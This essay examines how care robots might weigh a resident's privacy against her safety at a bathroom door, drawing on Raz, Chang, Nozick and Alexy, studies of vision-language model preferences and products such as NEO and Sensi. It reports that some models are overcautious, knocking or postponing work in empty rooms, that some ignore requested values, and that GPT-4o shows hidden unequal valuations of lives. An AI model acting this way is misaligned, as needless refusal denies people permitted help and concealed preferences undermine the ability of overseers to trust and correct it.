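Raz has a reason to resist even this. He imagines offering someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks the offer is insulting because part of being a companion is refusing to measure companionship against money. His claim is that people who would trade the two are not capable of companionship, not that companionship is worth more. Perhaps a daughter who says that her mother's modesty is worth a two-hundredth of a quick rescue has similarly failed to respect it. However, people undress for doctors without feeling that they have sold anything, so trading privacy for safety seems much less insulting than trading it for cash. Chang also objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in.

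### A robot that returns no verdict

A model can use a range of rates instead of a single one. Suppose the resident is sure only that a late rescue is between 50 and 200 times as bad as an intrusion. The designer can have the robot rank one option above another only if it is better at every rate in that range. This can reproduce all three of her judgements about the settings, because earlier deletion is an improvement at every rate but need not beat the discreet setting at every rate. This method fits the vagueness account most naturally. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving options intervals of value cannot represent parity.

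With this range, the robot should stay out if the probability of an emergency is below 0.5% and go in if it is above 2%. Between those probabilities, the range doesn't determine what the robot should do. Under the earlier assumptions about bathroom visits, the probability is in that gap from about minute 21 to minute 24 with the bell curve, and from about minute 26 to minute 33 with the long-tailed one.

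Knocking removes most of the difficulty. Suppose H is 200, c is between 1 and 4, and the probability of an emergency is 1%. Knocking then loses between 0.21 and 0.54, while staying out loses 2 and going in loses 1 to 4, so knocking is better at every rate in the range. It also usually moves the robot out of the gap, since silence raises the probability to about 9%. Knocking helps less when the resident answers only half the time, because silence then raises the probability to just under 2%, which is still inside the gap.

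Chang suggests that an AI system should recognise when options are on a par and let a person choose. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), the person can "commit", which also influences the system's later decisions, or "drift", which affects only the current one. A resident who says "always come in after half an hour" would be committing, and one who says "come in this time" would be drifting.

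But a robot outside a bathroom cannot put off the decision while it finds someone to ask, because waiting for an answer means staying out. If the resident has collapsed, the delay harms her. Wang also considers human supervision insufficient in many settings, partly because a system built to optimise cannot identify which choices are hard.

It is better for the resident to commit before anything goes wrong. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stick to that option, which would stop the robot from moving gradually to worse and worse settings. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots cannot create such reasons, and doubt that designers or users can create them for a fully autonomous robot. A bathroom rule seems an easier case, because the resident is deciding about her own body and can state the rule in advance.

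### When privacy is a right

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. A larger benefit does not by itself justify violating them. A guide to the book from Essential Scholars (2022) explains that these constraints protect people's capacity to plan their lives and act on their plans. They also forbid using one person as a means to another's ends.

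That last point rules out some of the calculations in the earlier sections. If Louis's daughters-in-law add 50 to H because a long wait would cause them trouble, their convenience becomes a reason to intrude on him. The point has less force when the robot enters for the resident's own sake. But planning one's own life includes deciding which risks to take, so a side constraint could still keep the robot out.

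The resident can waive her right to privacy. If she has said "come in if I don't answer the second knock", the robot does not violate that right by entering when she doesn't answer. Her answers in a swing-weighting interview are not a waiver. They help the designer predict what she would prefer, but even an accurate prediction does not give the robot permission to enter. The designer should therefore ask for permission separately, and ask whether it still applies on an evening when she has told the robot to stay out. If she never gave permission and is now unconscious, the robot can only act on a guess about what she would have agreed to, and a utility model is one way of making that guess.

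Defenders of utility models can also point out that rights give way when the danger is great enough, as when a neighbour breaks down the door after a cry for help. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises him for sliding from the claim that rights count "to some extent" to the claim that they count "entirely".

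A right that gives way at some point is still different from a weight. Suppose one robot weighs privacy against safety and goes in when the probability of an emergency reaches 0.5%, while another respects a right to be left alone until that probability reaches 5%. If both switch from a colour camera to a much less intrusive sensor, so that c falls from 1 to 0.3, the first robot's threshold falls to 0.15% and the second's stays at 5%. On 100 visits that each have a 1% probability of an emergency, the first robot goes in every time and finds one emergency on average. The second stays out every time, so on average one resident waits for help while 99 keep their privacy. Somebody who believes in the right has to accept that result and explain why the limit is 5% and not 3%.

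### Alexy's weight formula

Courts face the same problem when two constitutional rights conflict. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, offers a formula for how they balance one against the other. For the bathroom it is

weight of privacy = (Iₚ × Wₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₛ × Wₛ × Rₛ)

The subscripts p and s stand for privacy and safety. Iₚ is how seriously going in interferes with privacy, and Iₛ is how seriously staying out interferes with safety. Alexy uses 1 for a light interference, 2 for a moderate one and 4 for a serious one. W is the principle's abstract weight, or how much it matters regardless of the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, with 1 for reliable, 1/2 for plausible and 1/4 for "not evidently false".

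Privacy takes precedence if the result is above 1, and safety if it is below 1. At exactly 1, either action is permissible.

Suppose the intrusion and the danger are both serious, the abstract weights are equal, and the robot is certain to intrude if it goes in.

| Evidence that she has collapsed | Weight of privacy | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1/4) | (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/4) = 4 | Stay out |
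| Plausible (1/2) | (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/2) = 2 | Stay out |
| Firm (1) | (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1) = 1 | Either |

The first two results are sensible if the robot has not yet knocked. The third, a stalemate, is alarming because it lets the robot leave someone on the floor even when she is known to have collapsed. A stalemate is useful in a constitutional court because it leaves the legislature free to decide. A robot has no legislature to defer to, so the designer has to add a tie-breaking rule or change an input. Alexy accepts that the right to life has a greater abstract weight than general freedom of action. If safety has an abstract weight of 2 and privacy 1, the results become 2, 1 and 1/2, and the robot goes in when the evidence is firm.

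The reliability score is also not a probability. A robot may have excellent evidence that the probability of a collapse is 0.5%. The designer then has to decide whether to score this as weak evidence of a serious danger or reliable evidence of a light one. Both options give 4. At a probability of 50%, however, the choice changes the result, because "plausible evidence of a collapse" gives 2 and "reliable evidence of a serious risk" gives 1.

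Alexy responds to incommensurability by arguing that courts use a rough scale to compare how important free speech and dignity each are from the point of view of the constitution. They do not compare the two directly. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, he adds that, from this common point of view, incommensurability is just disagreement. This does not answer the small-improvement argument, in which one resident cannot rank two settings even though they disagree with nobody.

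His method handles her case better than his reply does. The scale is so coarse that a serious intrusion is still serious if the recording is deleted slightly earlier, so this small improvement does not break the stalemate. Before balancing anything, German courts also ask whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. Alexy's example is a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, meant to protect shoppers who might mistake them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down because a label would have protected shoppers equally well. The same test favours deleting the recording earlier if that makes no difference to safety, and knocking first if that would work as well as going in.

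### Whether the numbers do any work

Critics think the formula only restates a judgement the judge has already made. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, objects that the method does not limit judges' power because they assign the importance of each right themselves. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes whether the theory describes what the German court does, particularly when the court strikes down a statute.

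One of Alexy's own examples seems to support the critics, because he works out a score from the verdict. When the court upheld a ban on cannabis, it called the legislature's factual assumptions "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. He sets the harm to public health at its maximum of 4 and leaves out the abstract weights because he treats them as equal. A serious interference with liberty, also scored 4, would then give 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the ban would have been unconstitutional. Because the court upheld it, he infers that the interference was at most moderate.

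Alexy answers that the numbers stand for statements, such as "this interference with free expression is serious", and that judges have to defend those statements with arguments. In one 2006 decision, the court spent ten pages justifying its assessment of how serious an interference was. On his account, the formula shows which statements a verdict depends on and how they fit together. Even working backwards from the cannabis ruling is useful, because it reveals an assumption that a critic of the ban could attack.

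This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a way to organise an argument, but it implies that the formula cannot settle one. Alexy denies that anyone could measure interferences with rights on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which is the aim of a swing-weighting interview. In the bathroom example, one rating can also change the decision. If the designer calls the intrusion "moderate" because the robot's camera is off, the result with firm evidence falls from 1 to 1/2, and the robot must go in. A resident who thinks that any machine in her bathroom is a serious intrusion would know which rating to challenge, but she would need an argument about privacy to change it.

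## What robots driven by vision-language models prefer

The robots described so far follow numbers or rules that a designer wrote down. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, to pick the next action from the camera image and a description of the task. Designers give the model no rules or numerical weights for privacy and safety, so any trade-off it makes between them comes from its training.

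A care home can read the ranking in a hand-written governor, but researchers have to infer a neural network's preferences from its choices. "Prefer" here means only that the model picks one kind of action more often than another.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns pairwise choices into scores. It gives each option a positive number w, called its worth, and the probability of choosing option i over option j is

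P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Suppose a robot picks safety over efficiency two times out of three, and efficiency over privacy two times out of three. Worths of 4 for safety, 2 for efficiency and 1 for privacy fit both results. With these worths, the robot would pick safety over privacy four times out of five. If it does so only half the time, no set of worths fits all three results.

Researchers often report the logarithm of each worth, shifted so that the average is zero. The scores in this example are then 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and the formula becomes

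P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The gap of 1.39 between safety and privacy again gives 80%. As with utilities, only the differences matter.

A large gap between two utility values shows that one option is chosen consistently, but the preference may still be weak. Someone who always takes $11 over $10 would produce an enormous gap, even though the extra dollar hardly matters to them.

### How researchers built Robot Values

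In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) applied this method to household robots. Their dataset has 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scene. In one scene, water is on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could comfort her or clean the floor before anyone slips.

No camera recorded these scenes. Han and colleagues generated them in five steps:

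1. A language model writes a scenario based on a room, a time of day and the profile of a real person who answered the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries here. Bathrooms are one of ten room types.
2. A language model proposes 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value, such as privacy, dignity or efficiency.
3. For each person in the scene, a language model writes a first-person reaction to every action.
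4. A language model reads the reactions and names the value that each action puts first, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Another assigns that value to one of ten household norms.
5. An image generator draws the scene from the robot's point of view.

Automatic filters and a manual review of the images, which took one author about 30 hours, cut the original 16,000 scenarios to 8,707.

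The ten norms include safety (protecting people from danger), accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing), privacy, and security (safeguarding sensitive information).

Han and colleagues tested ten open models used in robotics, most of them small (2 to 8 billion parameters). Each model chose an action five times in every scene, with the options in a different order each time. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action over every rejected action that served a different norm. Safety actions are more common in the dataset than privacy actions (27% against 8%). This does not by itself raise safety's score, because a more common norm has more chances both to win and to lose.

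Safety and accommodation scored consistently high. Privacy and security scored lower across several models.

### Telling a model which value to put first

A low default score for privacy would matter less if a resident could tell the robot to put privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this by naming a value in the prompt and checking whether the model then picked an action that served it.

| Requested value | Correct choices, lowest to highest model | Picking at random |
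|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default choice | 65.3–79.7% | About 35% |
| Different from the model's default choice | 13.4–24.6% | About 20% |

The top row is weak evidence that the models followed the instruction, because a model that ignored it and repeated its usual choice would also do well. The bottom row is a better test, and six of the ten models did worse there than random choice would.

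The models often failed to choose a privacy-protecting action even when they recognised it as one. Han and colleagues asked them to name the value behind an action, to check whether they could tell which action served which value. When a model answered correctly, it was more likely to follow the instruction, but its accuracy in conflicting cases was still only 15.9% to 29.3%.

Accuracy in conflicting cases rose slightly, to between 15.9% and 31.2%, when the prompt gave the detailed value for the scene instead of a general norm. This suggests that a resident should tell the robot exactly what to protect, though these models would still usually do something else.

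Further training had a much larger effect. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 70% of the scenes and tested it on scenes not used in training. Its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. The test scenes came from the same generators and had the same kind of labels as the training scenes, so some of the gain may come from learning how this dataset assigns values. On a separate set of questions about values outside robotics, accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

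A robot that always obeyed a request to "put privacy first" would also be dangerous in the bathroom case. The request gives privacy lexical priority, meaning that no amount of danger can outweigh it, so the robot would stay outside even if it had heard the resident fall. The resident needs a robot that protects her privacy until the danger reaches a certain level, and Han and colleagues' test does not measure whether a robot does this.

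### From household scenes to the bathroom door

The Bradley–Terry scores average over thousands of scenes with different amounts of danger, so a low score for privacy is compatible with almost any break-even probability at the bathroom door. The rankings in the surveys of older people had the same problem.

A designer could measure the threshold more directly by prompting the robot's model many times with the same closed bathroom door and the same options, varying only the time the resident has been inside, from 5 minutes to an hour. The time at which the model usually switches from waiting to going in would show how it trades privacy against safety. Repeating the test with a resident who is prone to falls would show whether the model, unlike the wellbeing formula in the bathroom simulation, goes in sooner for her.

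The prediction also depends on which label the language model assigns to an action. Waiting outside because the resident asked could count as privacy, as accommodation, or as "command", the norm of following the owner's orders. Accommodation scored high and privacy scored low.

The filters also removed actions that overlooked major safety concerns, but no equivalent filter removed actions that overlooked privacy. The low privacy scores are more striking as a result, because the remaining privacy actions should have been reasonably safe. The safety filter also means the dataset probably contains few of the hardest choices, where protecting someone's privacy puts them in serious danger.

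Language models wrote the reactions of the people in the scenes, and no real resident said how much an action would bother them. Two authors checked samples of the automatic filtering. Their judgments matched the filter's results well on whether an action served its labelled value, but less well on which scenarios to keep. No physical robot carried out any of the actions.

### Larger models

Han and colleagues did not test large commercial models. They considered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, but its cost and usage limits made it impractical. Two other projects tested larger models and got more mixed results.

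*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested 16 language models on more than 400 written scenarios. Its benchmark, EAPrivacy, represents rooms as structured lists of objects and their positions, and describes sights and sounds in words. Five researchers familiar with American norms provided the human judgements.

The part of EAPrivacy closest to the bathroom case contains emergencies in which safety should override privacy, such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat. Given a right and a wrong action, every model in the main results chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and two versions of GPT-5 always did. This is encouraging, but a cry for help is much stronger evidence of an emergency than 20 minutes of silence, so we can infer little from the result about when a robot would enter the bathroom without hearing a cry.

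The models did much worse when they had to infer that something was private. In one scenario, someone hides a gift on a desk, and the robot is then told to move everything off the desk. When the models wrote their own plans, 71% to 98% of the plans disturbed the private item. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort disturbed it in 78% of trials. When Shen and colleagues instead gave that model three actions to choose from, only one of which disturbed the item, it picked an acceptable action every time. A multiple-choice test like the one in *Robot Values* may therefore make a robot look more careful than it would be when planning for itself.

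Some failures began with how the models interpreted the word "sensitive". When asked to list the sensitive objects in a room, 14 of the 16 models tended to name dangerous or fragile objects, such as a knife or a glass, and overlook private ones.

A model given written descriptions also doesn't have to recognise objects. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in a simulator with images and sound. When the social situation in a room changed, no model picked the most appropriate action more than 65% of the time. For example, nine out of ten models chose to talk to a resident while delivering water, even if the resident was on the phone. But some of the stronger models were too cautious, and knocked or postponed cleaning when an office was empty.

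In another test, the models had to work out a person's wishes from an earlier conversation. For example, one person might say they don't want the children to see their pill bottles, and another person who didn't hear this might ask the robot to move everything on the desk to a public cabinet. The model had to select the two harmless actions and leave out the one that exposed the private item. Gemini 3.1 Pro got this exactly right in 51% of cases, while most models scored below 30%. Random selection would score 14%.

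Gemini 3.1 Pro respected the person's privacy in 93% of its selections, so most of its failures were incomplete tasks. Several other models followed the command and included the private item. We therefore can't conclude from the small models in *Robot Values* that every vision-language model neglects privacy, and newer models may differ again.

The bathroom case also reverses the conflict in these tests, where a command threatens an unspoken wish for privacy. The resident at the bathroom door has stated her wish as a command. A model that tends to obey explicit instructions might both expose her pill bottles and leave her on the bathroom floor.

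### Fitting a utility function to a language model

A designer cannot get c or H from scores for ten broad norms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated each question with the options swapped.

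Their method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean is 76%. The model resembles a Bradley–Terry model, except that each outcome also has its own standard deviation, so choices can vary more for some outcomes than for others.

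Utility values fitted the preferences of larger models better. The largest models produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. A designer could use this method to look for a hidden exchange rate between intrusions and late rescues by asking the robot's model to choose between different numbers of each.

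The exchange rate would need careful reading, because Mazeika and colleagues fit utility to the logarithm of the quantity. Suppose that, compared with an ordinary day, the fitted loss is 1 + ln N from N intrusions and 6.3 from one late rescue. The loss from a single intrusion is then 1, so the break-even probability for one visit is 1/6.3, or about 16%. The exchange rate, about 200 intrusions to one late rescue, seems to imply a break-even probability of 0.5%, which is too low because each additional intrusion adds less loss than the one before.

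Other researchers doubt that fitted utilities mean much. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries, both with and without a neutral option, and found a ranking when the model had to take a side. Some apparent values may therefore come from the format of the question. This objection is weaker for a robot at a bathroom door, because the robot has no neutral option there. Still, a model with no settled preference might choose differently if the wording changed slightly.

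Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven newer models make coherent choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the utilities acted as motives, a model should write better for a prize it ranked highly. But judges preferred the work with the higher-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect an improvement.

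If fitted utilities predict a robot's choices, a designer can use them without treating them as motives. But this experiment is a reason to test the robot's choices in realistic tasks, because its answers to abstract questions may not match what it does in them.

If a designer asks a language model to estimate how much a particular resident values her privacy, the numbers may also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that someone would pay $100 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that $70 would make them indifferent to swapping the two. Ford and colleagues measured how far the models' answers departed from this consistency and concluded that a single utility function could not faithfully summarise them. A model might therefore rank a late rescue as worse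 than an intrusion every time and still give an unreliable ratio between them, which the break-even formula needs.

### Written rules for a robot

A designer can also add rules written in ordinary language to the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a list a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They argue that people can read and edit it, that different models can share it, and that a robot can cite the rule behind a refusal.

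Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their rules from images. Given an ordinary photograph of a home or office, a model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes that change. The model then lists good and bad actions for the new scene and writes rules to prevent the bad ones. Another program combines the rules and leaves out those that overlap or conflict.

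A language model can then amend each rule automatically. It invents a situation in which following the rule would lead to a bad result, changes the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For one constitution, amendments raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the human-written constitutions and the models without a constitution.

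Those percentages measure whether a model recognizes an undesirable instruction, such as leaving a kitchen unattended with the stove on, not how well it balances two legitimate values. One generated constitution requires the robot to "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans", to "respect the privacy and property of others", and to obtain consent before any action. If "always" is strict, the robot should enter the bathroom at the slightest danger, but the consent rule would keep it outside.

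Amendments could resolve the conflict, but they would bring back the question of a threshold. A rule to respect privacy fails when the resident has collapsed, so the process might add "unless someone may be in danger". That version fails when she is having a long bath, so it might become "unless there is good evidence of danger", which still leaves somebody to decide how much evidence is enough.

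A resident may find it easier to answer that question with a rule than a number. "Knock after 20 minutes, and come in if I don't answer the second knock" is clear to her, her family and the robot's manufacturer. Sermanet and colleagues say people should review a constitution before a robot uses it, and that the constitutions they generated are for research only.

A constitution also works only if the model follows it when a rule conflicts with the model's default choice. The small models in *Robot Values* mostly failed to do this. A larger model with a precise rule may do better, and a care home could check by running the closed-door test with and without the resident's rule in the prompt. If the robot goes in at the same time in both versions, the rule had no effect.

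## Putting the trade-off into a product

A care home that wanted to run the closed-door test in 2026 would struggle to find a robot on sale that decides for itself whether to go in. Makers mostly settle the conflict between privacy and safety in advance, with settings for which rooms the robot may not enter, when a remote operator may connect, and which sounds trigger an alert. Each setting implies an assumption about the break-even probability, even if nobody calculated it.

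### Rooms the robot may not enter

1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X plans to make the first US deliveries in 2026 and says NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling its movements. A robot like this might find a collapsed resident and call for help, but she could not rely on it to help her up.

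For jobs NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, who sees the home through cameras in the robot's head and controls the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The operator can connect only after the owner gives permission by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the connection. 1X promises to blur people in the video, but smartmania.cz points out that letters on a table would still be visible.

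Owners can also mark rooms such as the bathroom as off limits, but accounts differ on what this does. In the Czech account, NEO never enters such a room, even to clean it. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the ban applies when an operator is controlling the robot. Under the first account, an owner who marks the bathroom gives privacy lexical priority there. Under the second, the software might still take the robot in, and the owner needs to know what would make it do so.

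Requiring booked sessions protects a resident's privacy on ordinary days, but if she collapses, she cannot schedule a session or let in an operator who could judge whether she is hurt. 1X could let owners authorise an emergency session in advance, for example after two unanswered knocks. But under the earlier assumptions, a robot that knocks first still walks in on a well resident about twenty times for each real emergency it finds, and an operator would see her in the bathroom each time. Blurring the video would give her more privacy, but it might also hide an injury.

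1X wants recordings from homes to train its software. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it does not sell this data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out. Another Californian company, Tau Robotics, requires customers to allow recording in exchange for cleaning. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026) reports that Tau's remotely operated humanoids clean homes for up to three hours at no charge. Customers cannot turn the cameras off, and Tau keeps the footage indefinitely, sometimes with faces unblurred. The robots can clean toilets with a person's help, so the footage may well include bathrooms. By late 2026 Tau had eight robots and had completed almost 100 cleans.

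In 2022 Ramanayake and Nallur found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial elder-care robots, and guessed that a lack of agreed standards was the reason. The same seems true of NEO and Tau's robots. A forbidden room or a booked operator can protect a resident's wishes, but neither setting compares the privacy lost by acting with the danger of not acting. The evidence is limited because makers advertise features but rarely publish how their software decides, and because both companies offer their robots for housework, whereas the 2022 finding was about elder care.

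### Who set the threshold in the Sensi case

Sensi sells microphone systems to home-care agencies, which install them in their clients' homes. In June 2026, Wired reported that one system had sent a private conversation to carers after detecting the word "fall".

Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version from May 2024, explains that the system learns a baseline for each home and alerts the agency to anomalies, which range from exceptional care to a suspected fall. It assigns each anomaly a severity level. Sensi's software and the sounds of the home therefore determine the threshold for an alert. The page gives no figure for that threshold and describes no way for the resident to adjust it. She can switch the system off, although Sensi adds that "there is no need to".

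It is unclear what triggers an alert. On the same page, Sensi claims that its model detects sentiment without relying on particular keywords. But in Comfort Keepers' *No Cameras, No Compromises*, a care agency in Memphis tells families that Sensi responds to care-related sounds and keywords, which fits the Wired case better. Sensi may have changed its software in between, or may use both methods. Google gives a clearer rule for its home devices, which send audio when somebody uses the voice assistant or when a feature such as sound alerts needs it.

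A keyword can be weak evidence of a fall and still justify an alert. Suppose someone in the home says "fall" on half of the days when the resident has a serious fall and on a tenth of other days, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. At 1.3 serious falls a year, the rate from Fleming and Brayne's figures for people over 90, hearing the word raises the probability of a serious fall that day from about 0.4% to 1.8%. That is above the 0.5% threshold used earlier, so a phone call to the resident could be worthwhile, but about 98% of such alerts would come on days without a serious fall.

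Choosing what the alert contains is separate from choosing when to send it. A message reading "possible fall, 3.40 pm" reveals much less than a recording of what people said. But a carer who hears two people discussing the autumn weather in the recording can dismiss the alert without disturbing anyone. Sensi could ask the resident first and release the recording only if she did not answer, as the *PATROL* app does with its alerts. That would help less if the resident cannot hear the question or no longer understands it.

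### Who knew what the microphones could send

Under Sensi's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), the agency is solely responsible for obtaining any consent that the law requires from clients and staff. Sensi supplies sample wording, and the samples differ in how much they reveal:

- The notice for clients mentions "care-related audio clips".
- The notice for care workers warns that the devices may record conversations near them "regardless of the conversation's nature".
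- The wording for users has the person who turns on recording consent on behalf of everyone who enters the home.

The care workers' notice best describes what happened in the Wired case. A client who read only the sample notice for clients might reasonably expect the system to ignore private conversation, and Comfort Keepers tells families that Sensi "is not designed to capture or store general conversation". The client's sample notice also lacks instructions for opting out, which Sensi includes in a longer consent form for people who receive its text messages about a relative.

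The agency in Memphis advises families to present the system to a parent in terms of "what it offers rather than what it monitors", and it promises to respect a client's refusal. But a parent who has heard mainly about the benefits has not been asked to weigh them against the loss of privacy, so a designer can learn little from her agreement about how much she values privacy.

The benefits are also less certain than the advertising suggests. Sensi offers families "a 24/7 safety net" on its questions page, but its terms state in capital letters that the product is not an emergency response system and may be unavailable at any time. If nobody at the agency has to act on an alert at 3 am, the alert prevents much less harm, and a resident who agreed to the microphones for a quick rescue has given up her privacy for less protection than she expected.

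Chatbot developers must also decide when to pass on a private conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that human reviewers could refer a ChatGPT user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the user's privacy. In September 2025 it said it would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who have suicidal thoughts, and then the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. OpenAI defines these thresholds with words such as "imminent" instead of probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate how many false alarms it accepts. They can still see who may receive an alert and debate whether the thresholds are right. Human review probably prevents some needless calls to the police, but it also means that a stranger reads the conversation.

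### Situations nobody listed

A rule about bathrooms doesn't cover the same conflict in other rooms. In one of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, a robot that films a resident follows her to the bedroom door of another resident, who is bedridden and has not agreed to be filmed. If the first resident doesn't come out for an hour, the robot must weigh safety against privacy, as in the bathroom case, but going in would now also intrude on the other resident.

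One remedy is to add a small, separate safety program that takes over whenever the main software is about to break a basic rule. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built one for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Its rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They used a model checker to verify that the program obeys the rule, then tested the whole robot in simulation and in a laboratory. The main software can be complicated and unpredictable, because the verified program only has to act when an obstacle is too close.

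The method suits places with well-defined hazards, and the proof does not cover the sensors. It also isn't always safe for a care robot to stop. An inspection robot is unlikely to hit anything while standing still, but a care robot that stops outside the bathroom leaves the resident alone, even if they need help. The nearest equivalent to an emergency stop would be a rule that the robot must contact a person after a fixed time, regardless of its other software, but this works only if someone is available.

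### Decisions due before the evidence is in

Ramanayake and Nallur also describe a robot that watches a resident from the far side of her bedroom at night, because she does not want it to film her up close while she sleeps. It detects an unusual movement, but from that distance it cannot tell whether anything is wrong. Moving closer would give it better evidence but intrude on the privacy she asked for.

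The best remedy is to agree with the user in advance on a sequence of steps and a deadline for each. The robot might speak quietly, turn on a lamp if she doesn't answer, approach with its depth camera a minute later, and call a carer if it is still unsure. It takes the more intrusive steps only when the milder ones have failed.

The right deadlines depend on the emergency, however, which the robot has not yet identified. Spending five minutes on gentle questions may do little harm after a simple fall but could be fatal if the resident's heart has stopped. Deadlines short enough for a stopped heart would make the robot wake her many times when nothing is wrong. A designer can shorten the deadlines for a resident with a heart condition or sleep apnoea, which makes late responses less likely but unnecessary wakings more likely.

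### Preferences that change with health

A resident may have good reason to reject a setting she approved months earlier. A stroke, for example, increases the danger to her, but it may also make her value her remaining privacy more. IEEE's *How the AgeTech Industry Is Navigating Consent and Autonomy* adds that a person with early dementia may agree to monitoring one day and forget the next day what she approved.

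A care home can review the settings on fixed dates and after any fall, hospital stay or new diagnosis. It should let the resident reduce the monitoring immediately, but require a proper conversation before anyone increases it. Otherwise a relative who is frightened after a fall could turn on every camera, and nobody might remember to turn them off.

A review cannot recover a preference that the resident can no longer form or express. Reviews may also tend to increase monitoring, because the people who arrange them usually have views of their own. Relatives worry about accidents, and an agency may find a monitored client easier to look after. The home could invite someone with no stake in the outcome, such as an independent advocate, although few families will find one every six months.

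### Logs that reveal too much

If the robot leaves a resident on the floor for two hours, her family will want to know why. They need a record of what the robot detected, the probability it assigned to an emergency, the threshold it used and what it did. But a complete record of six bathroom visits a day is itself sensitive, because even without pictures, the times could suggest a urinary infection or a sleepless week.

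The robot can log its decisions and delete most of the evidence behind them. For an ordinary visit, it might keep only the software version and a note that nothing happened. When it knocks, enters or calls someone, it could keep the sensor data as well, and delete it after a week unless somebody asks for an investigation. With a threshold of 0.5%, the robot would knock during about 26 of its 2,190 visits to the resident each year, so it would discard the raw data from almost 99% of them.

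This policy can delete the evidence needed to find missed emergencies. If the microphone failed to register a thud, the robot would treat the visit as ordinary and delete the recording that could have exposed the fault. The home could keep data from any visit that a person later reports as an emergency, provided the report comes before the deletion. But if a resident struggled up alone after 40 minutes and told nobody, the recording would still be deleted.

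### Updates that move the threshold

Sensi's *Terms and Conditions* let the company change or withdraw any feature without prior notice. Under such terms, a maker could alter the balance between privacy and safety without changing anything the resident recognises as a setting. Suppose an update replaces the bell curve for bathroom visits with the long-tailed one. Her values for c and H and the 0.5% threshold stay the same, but the robot now goes in after 26 minutes instead of 21. The new curve may be more accurate, but she should still be told about the extra five minutes.

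The maker could run a fixed set of test cases before and after each update and publish the differences in plain language, such as "the robot now waits five minutes longer before knocking". It could also ask for consent again if the change exceeded a limit agreed in advance. A care home that could run the closed-door test itself would not have to rely on the maker's account.

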